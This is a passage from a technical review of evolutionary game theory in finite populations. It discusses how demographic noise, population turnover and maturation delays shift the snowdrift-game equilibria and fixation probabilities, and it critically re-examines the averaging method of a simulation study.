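The figure is 15% rather than 50%, even though x* is exactly in the middle, entirely because self-exclusion moves the equal-payoff point from ten cooperators to nine, one step nearer to all defectors. Traulsen and colleagues also add up each player's payoffs over all its games instead of averaging them, which makes selection stronger in larger populations. As a result, the product of all the ratios γ is e^(2β(N−1)), and the odds against cooperators grow with N. With averaged payoffs, the product would be e^(2β) at every N,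 and a shift of one individual would matter little.

Taylor and colleagues classified games by whether a lone mutant of each strategy is fitter than the residents, and whether it takes over with a probability above 1/N, the value without selection. They proved that eight of the 16 possible combinations of answers cannot occur, which leaves eight scenarios, compared with three for the replicator equation. In two of the eight, selection favours one strategy and opposes the other by both measures. In three, neither mutant can invade, and in the other three both can. These last three correspond to a stable mixture, but selection may favour takeover by both mutants or by only one.

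The scenario can change with N even when the payoffs stay the same, as in the earlier game with R = 1.9, S = 1.1, T = 2, P = 1 and x* = 1/2.

| Population size | Who can invade | Whose takeover selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Defectors | Defectors |
| 11 to 29 | Both | Defectors |
| 30 to 649 | Both | Both |
| 650 or more | Both | Cooperators |

In small populations, self-exclusion determines which strategy replaces the mixture. Its effect is negligible in large populations compared with that of the barriers, and the barrier towards all cooperators is slightly lower. The replicator equation does not predict either result.

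Under Taylor and colleagues' shortcut for large populations with a stable mixture, selection favours takeover by the first strategy but not the second exactly when RS > TP. The shortcut works in this example but is unreliable in general. In the snowdrift game P is zero, so it always gives cooperators as the favoured strategy, but the exact formula gives defectors at c/b = 0.9. The shortcut uses only the payoffs in nearly uniform populations, whereas a takeover depends on the payoffs at every mix in between.

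### When invasion analysis mispredicts fixation

A lone defector in the main example can invade but almost never takes over. The opposite can also happen. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) studies a snowdrift game in which each member of a group of n players chooses how much to contribute. Each player receives a benefit B that depends on the group's total contribution and pays a cost C that depends on its own. An infinite-population analysis tests only whether a rare mutant with a slightly different contribution does worse than the residents.

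In a finite population, a mutant's descendants can become common by chance, and this may change whether they do better or worse than the residents. For small mutations, the mutants' advantage changes linearly with their number. If each extra unit of contribution adds more benefit than the last, the advantage rises as mutants spread, so they can start at a disadvantage, gain an advantage later, and take over with a probability above 1/N.

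Whether this happens depends on the curvatures B″ and C″ at the residents' contribution. Selection opposes a rare mutant in a large population if C″ is greater than B″. For a broad class of birth-death rules, selection still favours fixation if C″ is less than (2n + 1)/3 times B″, where n is the group size. This condition comes from adding up the mutant's advantage over all stages of a takeover. For groups of five, invasion analysis gives the wrong answer about fixation whenever C″ is between 1 and 3.67 times B″. Molina and Earn confirmed one such case by simulating 200 individuals in groups of five, ten million times for each mutant strategy. Mutants took over more often than the neutral rate of 0.005, although selection opposed them when they were rare.

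Invasion analysis can mispredict fixation even in a large population. It has been proved reliable for every selection process, once the population is large enough, if the curvature of the costs, C″, is greater than (2n − 1) times the curvature of the benefits, B″, where n is the group size. For groups of five, the factor is nine. If C″ is smaller than that, some processes favour the mutant's fixation and others oppose it, however large the population. With diminishing returns, B″ is negative, and any strategy that resists invasion meets the condition automatically. Invasion analysis is therefore reliable for many snowdrift games, but the modeller has to check the curvature of the benefits first.

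### Competing groups

Early fixation can matter a lot when many small populations compete. McLoone and colleagues simulated 25 groups that each started with 10% cooperators. Within each group, individuals reproduced and died by the Moran rule. Occasionally a whole group copied itself, and the copy replaced a randomly chosen group. Groups with higher average payoffs copied themselves more often.

With ten individuals per group, cooperation rose well above the replicator equilibrium at all three cost-to-benefit ratios tested (0.25, 0.67 and 0.9). Chance soon left some groups with only cooperators. These groups have the highest average payoff, so they spread. The increase at 0.9 is the most informative because a large isolated group would end up all defectors at that ratio. With 100 individuals per group, cooperation clearly exceeded the equilibrium only at the lowest ratio, and with 1,000 it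 did not clearly exceed it at any ratio. Large groups stay close to their equilibrium for the whole run, so there is little variation between groups for competition to act on.

In a second set of runs, the cost of shovelling differed between groups. Cooperation exceeded the prediction at every group size, but this did not require demographic noise, because groups with a low cost had more cooperators and higher payoffs and so replaced the others. The first set is therefore better evidence about noise.

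### Are lasting mixtures rare?

Chalub and Souza (2026) argue in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* that lasting mixtures are rare, except possibly in populations of intermediate size. This seems to contradict the exponential lifetimes. They argue that this rarity could help explain why large natural populations have less genetic diversity than neutral theory predicts. For two-player games, they find that the Moran process matches a replicator equation with a stable mixture only if x* is exactly one half.

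The disagreement comes mainly from what Chalub and Souza count as a match. They require a plateau in the fixation probability that stays strictly between 0 and 1 as N goes to infinity. Both strategies must therefore keep a real chance of winning, which requires equal barriers on the two sides. In the main example, the plateau rises to 1 because defectors are practically always the ones lost, so the mixture does not count as a match even though it lasts 2.6 billion generations at N = 1,000. The criterion concerns which strategy wins in the end, and Chalub and Souza state that they do not study how the process unfolds over time.

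A further assumption is that selection weakens as the population grows, in proportion to N^(−α) with α between 0 and 1. The barrier exponent still grows, but more slowly, in proportion to N^(1−α). If α is one half and g is 0.5 at N = 100, the exponent in the example reaches 20 at N = 10,000, compared with N = 1,000 under constant selection. The barrier would stop growing only if selection weakened as fast as 1/N.

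Their only evidence about lifetimes is a calculation for N = 100, in which mixtures with x* near one half lasted longest. That agrees with the barrier exponents, because the lower of the two barriers is highest when x* is in the middle. But they take it as a sign that lifetimes may not be exponentially long at other values of x*, and a population of 100 is too small to show that. At x* = 0.8 the mixture lasts only 150 generations in a population of that size, and the exponential growth of the lifetime with N becomes obvious only in larger populations.

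When the two barriers are almost equal, a tiny change in payoffs decides which strategy wins in a large population, so rounding errors can make computed fixation probabilities wrong. In a symmetric four-player game that starts with equal numbers of both strategies, each must win with probability one half. But when Chalub and Souza evaluated the exact sums in Python and Julia, the computed probability for one of the strategies fell towards zero as N increased.

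## When the population size also fluctuates

In the models so far, the population size N stayed fixed because every newcomer replaced someone else. If births and deaths are separate events, the population size, now written n, varies. This adds another way for noise to move the average, because a varying population size favors the strategy whose members reproduce and die less often.

### Why lower turnover helps

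Let β_C be the birth rate of a cooperator and μ_C its death rate. Its net growth rate is r_C = β_C − μ_C, and its turnover is v_C = β_C + μ_C. The birth of a cooperator raises the cooperators' share x by (1 − x)/(n + 1). The death of a cooperator lowers it by (1 − x)/(n − 1), which is slightly more. There are nx cooperators, so for large n their births and deaths change the expected share at a rate of

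x(1 − x)[β_C(1 − 1/n) − μ_C(1 + 1/n)] = x(1 − x)(r_C − v_C/n).

The births and deaths of defectors change the defectors' share in the same way. Subtracting their contribution gives

A(x) = x(1 − x)[(r_C − r_D) − (v_C − v_D)/n].

The first difference is ordinary selection. The second is new, and it counts against the strategy with the higher turnover.

Suppose five individuals out of ten cooperate. One more cooperator raises the share to 6/11, or 54.5%, and one fewer lowers it to 4/9, or 44.4%. If the two events are equally likely, the expected share falls from 50% to 49.5%. The gain changes the share less than the loss does because a gain enlarges the population and a loss shrinks it. This reduction affects both strategies, but it occurs more often for the one with more births and deaths. It does not occur in a population of fixed size N, where a gain and a loss both change the share by 1/N.

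Bhat and Guttal (2025), in *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics for Finite Populations and the Noise-Induced Reversal of Selection*, derived this equation for any number of strategies. Each strategy gains from faster growth and lower turnover than the population average. They call the second effect noise-induced selection and trace it to John Gillespie's 1970s work on variation in offspring numbers. Shpak (2007), in *Selection Against Demographic Stochasticity in Age-Structured Populations*, applied the same idea to life histories. In a finite population, a genotype with less variable offspring numbers can win even if its mean fitness is slightly lower.

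Bhat and Guttal distinguish this direct effect from an indirect one, in which the peak shifts towards the side with less noise. The indirect effect can also occur at fixed N. When turnover differs between strategies, the two effects can reinforce or oppose each other. *A stochastic field theory for the evolution of quantitative traits* (Bhat, 2024) extends the equations to traits that vary continuously, such as beak length.

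If two strategies grow equally fast, turnover alone affects which one takes over. Bhat and Guttal write that the expected share of the faster-living type then falls to zero. This overstates the effect, because the share stops changing once either type is lost. In the diffusion approximation, cooperators take over with probability

x v_D/[(1 − x)v_C + x v_D].

If cooperators have a turnover of 3, defectors have a turnover of 2, and each group makes up half the population, cooperators still win 40% of the time. This probability does not depend on the population size n, because the turnover effect and the random scatter both slow down in proportion to 1/n.

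### Does the snowdrift equilibrium move?

Suppose that payoffs add wπ to the birth rate and that everyone has the same death rate, which rises with crowding. The difference in growth and the difference in turnover are then both w(π_C − π_D), so

A(x) = (1 − 1/n) g x(1 − x)(x* − x).

The new term is zero at x*, where both strategies earn the same, so it does not move the equilibrium. It weakens the pull towards x*, multiplying it by 1 − 1/n. If payoffs lower the death rate instead, the factor is 1 + 1/n and the equilibrium is also unchanged. In both cases the curvature of A still shifts the average, as it does at fixed N.

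The equilibrium does move if the strategies have different turnover at x*. Since their growth rates are equal there, the one with more births must also have more deaths. Setting A(x) to zero gives a shift of

(v_D − v_C)/(gn).

Take b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.2 again, so that x* = 0.8 and g = 0.5. Let a cooperator at x* average one birth and one death per generation, and a defector average 1.5 of each. Turnover, which is births plus deaths, is then 2 for cooperators and 3 for defectors. In a population of about 1,000, the equilibrium rises by 1/(0.5 × 1,000) = 0.002, or two cooperators. At n = 100, it rises by 0.02.

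For n = 1,000, the curvature shift is +0.0105, about five times as large as the new term's 0.002. If both strategies had a turnover of 2, the curvature shift would be +0.0075. The defectors' faster turnover therefore raises the average by 0.005, with 0.003 coming from the larger curvature shift and 0.002 from the new term.

The shift is also small compared with the scatter, which has a standard deviation of 0.053 in the example. In *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks*, Wang, Li and Liu (2025) found that the number of individuals playing each strategy fluctuates around a stable deterministic equilibrium with a variance proportional to the carrying capacity, the population size the environment can support.

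A difference in death rates alone has a much larger effect, which noise does not cause. If defectors die at a rate 0.05 higher than cooperators, with no extra births to compensate, the equilibrium rises by 0.05/g = 0.1 at every population size. In a simulation with separate births and deaths, the deterministic equilibrium therefore has to include any such difference before the remaining shift can be attributed to turnover.

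### Cooperators who enlarge the population

The best-known claim that noise can favour cooperation comes from *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (Constable, Rogers and colleagues, 2016). In the model, producers make a public good, such as an enzyme that digests food outside the cell, which raises the birth rate of everyone nearby. Individuals die from crowding. Production lowers a producer's own birth rate by a small fraction ε, while non-producers get the same benefit without this reduction. The deterministic equations therefore always end with only non-producers, as in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a snowdrift game. But a population of producers is larger than a population of non-producers.

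The full model tracks the number of producers, the number of non-producers and the amount of the public good. Constable and colleagues reduced these three variables to one by separating fast changes from slow ones. If the cost of production is small, crowding and the supply of the good quickly bring the total population to the size that its current mix can support, while the mix changes slowly. On a graph with producers on one axis and non-producers on the other, these supported sizes form a line from a population of only producers to one of only non-producers. Noise repeatedly pushes the population off this line, and it returns quickly, but not always to the point it left. Because producers support a larger population, the line is tilted, and the population returns on average to a point with slightly more producers.

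This bias affects the number of producers but not their share. With no cost, both types have the same birth and death rates, so the turnover formula gives no expected change in the share. Accordingly, Constable and colleagues found that producers then take over with a probability equal to their initial share. Producers have an advantage because they invade smaller populations. A lone producer starts with a share of 1/N_0, where N_0 is the average size of a population of non-producers, while a lone non-producer starts with the smaller share 1/N_P, where N_P is the average size of a population of producers. *Exploiting fast-variables to understand population dynamics and evolution* (2017) treats this advantage separately from the advantage of low turnover.

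When production has a cost, a lone producer is still more likely to take over than a lone non-producer if

ε < ln(N_P/N_0)/N_0.

This is Constable and colleagues' condition for a reversal of selection, rewritten in terms of the two population sizes. If the population would hold 200 individuals when all are producers and 100 when none are, selection reverses only if production lowers the birth rate by less than 0.7%. If both sizes are a hundred times larger, the limit falls to 0.007%. Simulations of the full model agreed well with the formula.

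How much this reversal means depends on the comparison. The table uses the same approximation with N_P = 200 and N_0 = 100.

| Probability of taking over | No cost | Cost of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lone producer among non-producers | 1.00% | 0.77% |
| Lone non-producer among producers | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Producers, starting as half the population | 50% | 44% |

With a cost of 0.5%, the lone producer does better than the lone non-producer but worse than it would without the cost. When the two types start in equal numbers, producers are more likely to lose. Constable and colleagues note this dependence on the starting state and compare it to the ecological distinction between species that do well after disturbances and those that do well in crowded, stable conditions.

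The supply of mutants also matters. If every individual is equally likely to mutate, the population of 200 produces twice as many mutants as the population of 100. Non-producers then replace producers about 1.6 times as often as producers replace non-producers. The reversal therefore requires roughly equal numbers of invasion attempts in each direction. Constable and colleagues mention that larger populations produce more mutants but leave mutation out of their model.

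Dividing the population into patches makes the reversal easier. Producer patches hold more individuals and so send out more migrants. If migration is rare and the public good stays within its patch, this doubles the highest cost to producers at which the reversal still occurs. The relevant population size is then that of a single patch, regardless of the number of patches. In a simulation of 10,000 patches that each started with one producer and one non-producer, producers increased, whereas non-producers took over in the deterministic version. Producers lose their advantage if individuals migrate too much or the good spreads too easily.

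### Very variable numbers of offspring

Reversal can also happen without cooperators enlarging the population. In *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2022) let the payoff affect both the mean and the variance of the number of offspring. Each unit that a payoff adds to the expected number of offspring also adds δ units to the variance. The value of δ is 1 if offspring arrive independently and one at a time, but it can be much larger if they arrive in litters.

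With a carrying capacity of M, and with selection weak enough for the total to settle before the mix changes, the expected change becomes

A(x) = (1 − δ/M) g x(1 − x)(x* − x).

For δ = 1 this is the earlier result, with its factor of 1 − 1/n. The strategy with the higher payoff has more variable offspring numbers, which puts it at a disadvantage, and this disadvantage grows with δ. When δ equals M, it exactly cancels the benefit of having more offspring. Above M, the strategy with the lower payoff gains.

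The equilibrium of the snowdrift game stays at x* but becomes unstable above the threshold. If the share of cooperators falls slightly below x*, they earn more than defectors, but their share still falls further. The population ends up with nearly all cooperators or nearly all defectors, depending on which side of x* it starts, as it would in a coordination game. Wang and colleagues also calculated the long-run distribution, with a new mutant reintroducing any strategy that dies out. For large enough δ, the distribution has peaks at the two ends instead of a single peak in the middle.

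Below the threshold, a large δ still weakens the pull towards x*. At δ = M/2 the pull is half as strong, which doubles the curvature shift.

The threshold is high. With a carrying capacity of 100, a payoff that raises the expected number of offspring by 0.01 must raise its variance by more than 1. Wang and colleagues simulated individual births and deaths in a prisoner's dilemma with carrying capacities of 100 and 200, using 50 million runs for each setting. As predicted, cooperators did better than they would without selection once δ exceeded the carrying capacity.

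The model reaches such values of δ by making individuals with higher payoffs reproduce less often but in larger litters. Its baseline settings imply a mean litter of five when litter sizes follow a Poisson distribution. For δ = 140, an increase in payoff then has to raise the mean litter size by about 67 times as much as it raises the expected number of offspring per unit of time. The reversal requires the variance to rise this steeply with the payoff. Offspring numbers do vary widely in many species, particularly in the open sea, but high variance that is the same for both strategies only adds scatter. With enough scatter, any game can look like a coordination game, because nearly all individuals usually play the same strategy.

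### Losing the defectors, then everyone

A population that varies in size can also die out. In *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations*, Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015) studied this risk in a model where payoffs affect survival. All individuals reproduce at the same rate, but when two meet, competition may kill one of them. The higher an individual's payoff from the encounter, the less likely it is to die. They chose this design because linking payoffs to births in pairwise encounters makes a population of a single type either die out or grow without limit, even when competition occurs at fixed rates.

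In their snowdrift example, R = 1, S = 0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0.05, and a population of cooperators alone has about 1,000 members. The mixed equilibrium has about 964 cooperators and 18 defectors, so 98% cooperate. For the same payoffs, the replicator equation gives x* = 0.45/0.95, or 47% cooperators.

The deterministic equations for this model already put the equilibrium at 98%, so noise does not cause this difference of 51 percentage points. The death rate in an encounter is inversely proportional to the payoff, so two defectors who meet are 20 times as likely to suffer a death as two cooperators. Both strategies have equal birth and death rates at that equilibrium, so the turnover term does not move it.

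Noise removes the defectors. There are only 18, so an unlucky run of deaths can easily eliminate them, after which the cooperators return to about 1,000. If births and spontaneous deaths occur at rates of 0.6 and 0.1, as in the paper's other examples with large populations, the barrier exponent for losing the defectors is only about 3. In the fixed-size example with N = 1,000 it was 20, which made the mixture last for billions of generations. So even in a total population of nearly 1,000, a mixture may not last if one strategy has few members.

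The whole population usually dies out in two steps. Chance first removes one strategy, typically the rarer one, and later the other. Huang and colleagues showed three simulated runs of another game with a stable mixture, each starting with ten individuals of each type. One run lost the first type, one lost the second, and in the third both died out early. Every such population eventually dies out, so an average over time is meaningful only for the period before extinction. A population of only cooperators is larger than one of only defectors and less likely to die out, an advantage that models with a fixed population size cannot show.

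### How far the 1/n objection goes

The obvious objection to all of these effects is that they shrink as 1/n and matter only when growth rates are nearly equal. Bhat and Guttal's own example shows how nearly. Suppose that one type has both more births and more deaths than the other, with a death rate higher by e and a net growth rate higher by s. Turnover reverses the expected change only if

(n − 1)s < 2e.

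With e = 0.5, the growth advantage must be below about 0.01 per generation at n = 100 and below 0.0001 at n = 10,000. Few real pairs of strategies are this evenly matched at every mixture.

A snowdrift game meets the condition of nearly equal growth rates without fine-tuning, because selection makes them equal at x*. But selection also pushes the population back toward x*, which is why the shift has g in the denominator. The objection is therefore correct for a stable mixture in a large, well-mixed population. At n = 10,000, the shift in the example is 0.0002.

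The objection is less convincing when the strategies have no stable mixture and grow at almost the same rate. Noise then has no strong selection to overcome, so even a slight bias can influence which strategy eventually wins. The objection is also weaker when a large population consists of small patches with little migration between them. Highly variable offspring numbers can also offset the effect of a larger population, but only if the variance depends on payoff as steeply as Wang and colleagues require.

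### Yeast and sugar

The closest laboratory counterpart to these models is baker's yeast growing on sucrose. Some cells produce invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. About 99% of these sugars diffuse away to other cells. Producers spend resources making the enzyme, while cells without the gene for it, SUC2, can use the sugars without doing so.

In 2009, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden grew the two types together. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, most of their mixtures settled at an equilibrium with both strains present, as in a snowdrift game. *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* explains that the producers could not make the nutrient histidine, which let the experimenters tune the producers' relative fitness and so adjust the balance between the strains.

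This coexistence does not need noise, because producers keep about 1% of the sugar they release, which gives them an advantage when they are rare and little sugar is available. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, argue that the replicator equation is the wrong baseline here because it assumes that the two strains would grow equally fast without the game. In their example with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperators have twice the intrinsic growth rate of defectors, and the deterministic equations for the two population sizes settle at 37.5% cooperators instead of none. A deterministic difference between the strains can therefore shift the outcome hundreds of times further than the turnover effect does in the examples above.

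Later yeast experiments also point to deterministic causes. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* reports that sparse populations grow slowly because the cells cannot release enough sugar, so a culture needs a minimum starting size to survive repeated dilution. Population size and the frequency of producers affect each other, but this feedback would exist even without demographic noise. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* attributes a rise in producers to their keeping more of the sugar.

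Constable and colleagues' explanation relies on the population being largest when it consists only of producers. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) complicates this explanation by showing that a group of yeast can do best with a mixture of producers and non-producers.

Constable and colleagues compare their spatial model with an experiment on agar plates. Non-producers that started as 1% of the yeast failed to invade and were undetectable after about 800 generations. This agrees with the model but does not show that noise was the cause, because producers on a plate also tend to have other producers as neighbours and so keep more of the sugar among themselves. In well-mixed cultures, they expect populations to be far too large for noise to reverse selection.

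None of these experiments measured the shift caused by turnover. With the same g and difference in turnover as in the numerical example, the shift would be two cells in a culture of a million. A test would need much smaller populations, separate measurements of births and deaths, and several population sizes. Growing the same strains at the same density in smaller volumes would reduce n without changing how the cells share the sugar. A shift due to noise should then grow in proportion to 1/n, while one due to privatised sugar or unequal growth rates should stay the same.

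## Checking a reported shift in a snowdrift game with juveniles

*Intrinsic noise in structured replicator dynamics modelling time delays* (Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi, 2024) reports that delays favour cooperation in a finite population. Players must mature before they can play. If cooperators and defectors take equally long to mature, the deterministic equations predict 50% cooperators whatever the delay. In the simulations, the share is above 50% and rises with the delay. Calculation supports the direction of this effect, but its size seems to depend on how the simulations were averaged and, at long delays, perhaps also on runs that had lost all their defectors.

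### The model

The paper combines two lines of work. *Stochastic fluctuations through intrinsic noise in evolutionary game dynamics* (Tao and Cressman, 2007) lets the population size vary by giving every individual a background fitness that falls as the population grows. *Stochastic fluctuations in frequency-dependent selection* (Tao, Cressman and colleagues, 2008) finds similar fluctuations around a stable equilibrium in a genetic model with one gene and two alleles.

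The other line of work concerns delays. Miękisz and Bodnar (2021), in *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays*, made births depend on payoffs at an earlier time and found that the equilibrium share moves continuously as the delays change. These equations are hard to solve because the future depends on a whole stretch of the past. Fic, Bastian and colleagues (2024), in *Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics*, avoided the problem by putting newborns in a "kindergarten", which they leave at a constant rate, so the delay τ becomes the average of an exponentially distributed waiting time. Populations in this model either grow exponentially or die out, so Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi added deaths from crowding.

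The state of their model consists of four numbers: n_C and n_D adults and j_C and j_D juveniles of the two strategies. With n adults and j juveniles in total, the events for strategy i are:

| Event | Effect | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | One more juvenile | n_i π_i |
| Maturation | A juvenile becomes an adult | j_i/τ_i |
| Death of a juvenile | One fewer juvenile | β j j_i |
| Death of an adult | One fewer adult | β n n_i |

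Only adults play the snowdrift game, with b = 6, c = 4 and β = 0.01. The payoffs are π_C = (4n_C + 2n_D)/n and π_D = 6n_C/n. Because these payoffs include self-interaction and there is no mutation, the corrected equilibrium for equal delays is exactly 0.5. The turnover formula gives no shift either, because both strategies have the same birth and death rates there.

The delay does change the population size. At equilibrium the average payoff is 3. Adults must mature as fast as they die, which gives j/τ = βn², and juveniles must be born as fast as they mature or die, which gives 3n = j/τ + βj². Eliminating j leaves

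3 = βn + β³τ²n³.

Without a delay, n is 300. With a delay of 10, the equation becomes 3 = 0.01n + 0.0001n³, so there are 30 adults and 90 juveniles.

For each setting, Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi used Gillespie's algorithm to run 1,000 simulations of the model, each 100,000 steps long and typically starting with 30 adults of each strategy and no juveniles. They then averaged the share of cooperators among adults over the last 1,000 steps of all runs.

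### Results for unequal delays

A longer maturation delay normally hurts the strategy that has it. In the simulations, however, cooperators could mature slightly more slowly than defectors and still make up more than half of the adults. This held up to a cooperator delay of 5.35 when the defector delay was 5, and up to 2.1 when the defector delay was 2.

These thresholds reveal how large the simulated shift was. An adult produces π_i juveniles per unit of time, and a fraction 1/(1 + βjτ_i) of them survive to adulthood. At equilibrium, the product must equal the adult death rate βn for both strategies, so

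π_C − π_D = β²nj(τ_C − τ_D).

For delays of 5.35 and 5, the deterministic share of cooperators is 46.0%. The simulated average was about 50%, or about 4 percentage points higher. For delays of 2.1 and 2, the deterministic share is 47.4%, and the simulated average was about 2.6 points higher.

The paper also reports that defectors disappear at different thresholds in the two models. With a defector delay of 5, cooperators took over the whole adult population at cooperator delays below about 3 in the simulations but below about 2 in the deterministic model. The deterministic figure looks wrong, because a rare defector among cooperators has a payoff of 6 and, by the survival formula, fails to replace itself whenever the cooperator delay is below about 3.1. The two models therefore agree on this threshold.

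### The explanation in the paper

Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi explain the shift by comparing birth rates after one random change. With 30 adults of each strategy, cooperators and defectors each produce 90 juveniles per unit of time. If one adult is then added, it is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector.

| Adults | Cooperator births | Defector births |
|---|---|---|
| 31 cooperators, 30 defectors | 93.51 | 91.47 |
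| 30 cooperators, 31 defectors | 89.51 | 91.47 |
| Average | 91.51 | 91.47 |

Cooperators come out slightly ahead on average. The paper also reports that this lead is larger in smaller populations and that longer delays make the adult population smaller.

The arithmetic is correct, but it describes only the birth rates one step away from equilibrium. The long-run share also depends on deaths, on how often the population visits every other state, and on how strongly selection pulls it back from each. More births for one strategy do not guarantee that its share will rise. If newborns became adults immediately, the birth rates in the table would be the same, but the expected share of cooperators would fall by 0.0081 per unit of time in the first row and rise by the same amount in the second, so the two changes would cancel.

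With a juvenile stage, the share of cooperators among juveniles lags behind the share among adults. The changes above and below one half therefore no longer cancel, and the small lead in births can build up among the juveniles. This makes the paper's mechanism plausible, but finding the size of its effect requires a calculation over the whole distribution.

The paper also plots the average of 1,000 runs over time. In that average, the gap between the birth probabilities of cooperators and defectors is wider at a delay of 10 than at a delay of 1. The wider gap fits the explanation, but it would also appear if some of the runs had no defectors left.

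### How large the shift should be

Let x be the share of cooperators among adults and y their share among juveniles. With equal delays, the expected changes per unit of time are

adults: (j/τ)(y − x)/(n + 1)

juveniles: n(xπ_C − yπ̄)/(j + 1).

Deaths drop out because crowding affects both strategies equally. Both expressions must average zero in the long run, the same condition that gave the curvature formula for a population of fixed size. Expanding them to second order around one half gives the average share. The variances and covariances in that expansion come from the linear noise approximation, which treats fluctuations as Gaussian and the pull back to equilibrium as proportional to the displacement.

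| Delay, both strategies | Adults | Juveniles | Standard deviation of x | Average over time | Average over steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 0.05 | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 121 | 147 | 0.07 | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| 2 | 82 | 134 | 0.09 | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| 5 | 47 | 109 | 0.12 | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| 10 | 30 | 90 | 0.15 | 52.1% | 55.5% |

The average over time rises with the delay, as Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi found. At a delay of 10, noise adds about two percentage points, or roughly 0.6 of an adult.

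The last column counts every simulation step equally, which is how the paper describes its averages. This is the same recording error as in the four-player game. When cooperators are common, payoffs are higher and the population tends to be larger, so more births and deaths happen per unit of time. Counting steps equally therefore gives too much weight to cooperative states.

The thresholds for unequal delays provide a check, since they implied a shift of about 4 points near a delay of 5 and 2.6 points near a delay of 2. The step averages predict 3.5 and 1.9, while the time averages predict only 1.3 and 0.8. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.4 points at a delay of 5 and 0.3 at a delay of 2. The threshold of 2.1 is also rounded, which adds about another point of uncertainty to the estimate near a delay of 2. The step averages fit clearly better at a delay of 5, so more than half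 of the reported shift there probably comes from the averaging.

The main remaining question is whether the delay matters in itself or only because it shrinks the population. An earlier version of the paper, *Intrinsic noise in the compartment model of time delays in evolutionary games*, notes that raising β also raises cooperation at fixed delays, and suggests that small populations favour cooperators. With no delay, β = 0.1 gives 30 adults, the same number as a delay of 10 at β = 0.01. For the population with no delay, the calculation predicts 50% cooperation when averaged over time but about 55% when averaged over steps. Averaged over steps, a small population with no delay would look almost as cooperative as one with a long delay.

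### Where the linear noise approximation breaks down

The calculated shifts are least reliable in the last row of the table. Wang and colleagues discuss the limits of the approximation in their November 2025 paper on environmental feedback, which also builds on Tao and Cressman. In their model, all individuals die at the same rate, birth rates fall with crowding, and payoffs matter more as the population fills its environment. They expand the random process in powers of the carrying capacity. At leading order, noise adds variance but leaves the average number of individuals playing each strategy at its deterministic value.

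The shifts in the table come from the next order of such an expansion. Wang and colleagues warn that higher-order terms become necessary as the carrying capacity falls, and they leave out what happens near the boundary. Their main simulations used a capacity of 10,000, which gives about 3,000 individuals of each strategy.

The juvenile model with a delay of 10 has about 15 adult defectors. Random fluctuations can easily bring that number to zero for a while. No expansion around the equilibrium describes what happens if the juvenile defectors disappear too.

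### Could surviving runs have lost their defectors?

Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi average over populations that have not died out. They correctly call the empty population the only absorbing state, since it is the only single state the process cannot leave. But without mutation, a strategy with no adults or juveniles left cannot return, and the population then consists only of the other strategy until it dies out.

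If the cooperators are lost, the remaining defectors earn nothing from each other, so there are no births. Any remaining juveniles mature or die, the adults die one by one, and the run ends long before 100,000 steps. Fic and colleagues also found that all-defector populations die out in their deterministic model. If the defectors are lost, the remaining cooperators earn 4 each. With a delay of 10, they settle at about 33 adults and 110 juveniles and can last for a long time.

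Conditioning on survival therefore excludes runs that lose their cooperators from the average but keeps runs that lose their defectors, which count as 100% cooperation. If enough runs lost their defectors, the average would exceed 50% even if the share of cooperators in mixed populations did not change. The excess would also grow with the delay, because a population is much more likely to lose a strategy with 30 adults than with 300.

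This is a hypothesis, since the paper does not report how many runs still had both strategies at the end. The earlier version states that no population went extinct in its first set of simulations, and mentions Tao and Cressman's advice to start with at least 20 adults of each strategy. Defectors could still have been lost, because a population of only cooperators is not extinct, and the starting numbers don't matter once the population has shrunk to its equilibrium size.

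We can estimate the odds roughly from a simpler process in which 30 adults reproduce by the Moran rule, with these payoffs as fitness and no juvenile stage. Starting from an even mix, this population loses its defectors after about 160 adult lifetimes on average. A run of the juvenile model with a delay of 10 also covers about 160 adult lifetimes, because 189 events happen per unit of time and an adult lives for 3.3 units. In that model, a strategy with no adults can return from the kindergarten, which could make the wait several times longer. If the wait tripled, 28% of runs would still have lost their defectors by the end, and the average over steps would be about 68% instead of 55.5%.

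Defectors are much less likely to be lost at shorter delays. In the Moran comparison, the barrier exponent towards all cooperators is about 0.118 per adult, which gives a total of 3.5 at a delay of 10, 5.5 at a delay of 5 and 9.6 at a delay of 2. Lost defectors can't explain the excess at a delay of 2, and the calculated step average accounts for most of the excess at a delay of 5. The hypothesis therefore matters mainly for the longest delays in the paper.

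### Tests that would separate the explanations

All of these tests need only the existing simulation code.

1. Plot the full histogram of the share of cooperators at the end of the runs. A shift caused by noise would show up as one broad hump with an average slightly above 50%. Lost defectors would add a separate spike at 100%. The count should include juveniles, because a population with no adult defectors may still have some in the kindergarten.
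2. Average only over runs that still have both strategies, and report how many runs that excludes. If the excess at a delay of 10 falls from well above 55% to about 55%, lost defectors caused the difference.
3. Weight every state by the time the population spends in it. The calculation predicts that the average among mixed populations then falls to about 52% at a delay of 10 and 51% at a delay of 5.
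4. Remove the delay and set β to 0.1, so that there are again 30 adults. If the time-weighted average among mixed populations returns to 50%, the delay has an effect of its own beyond making the population smaller.
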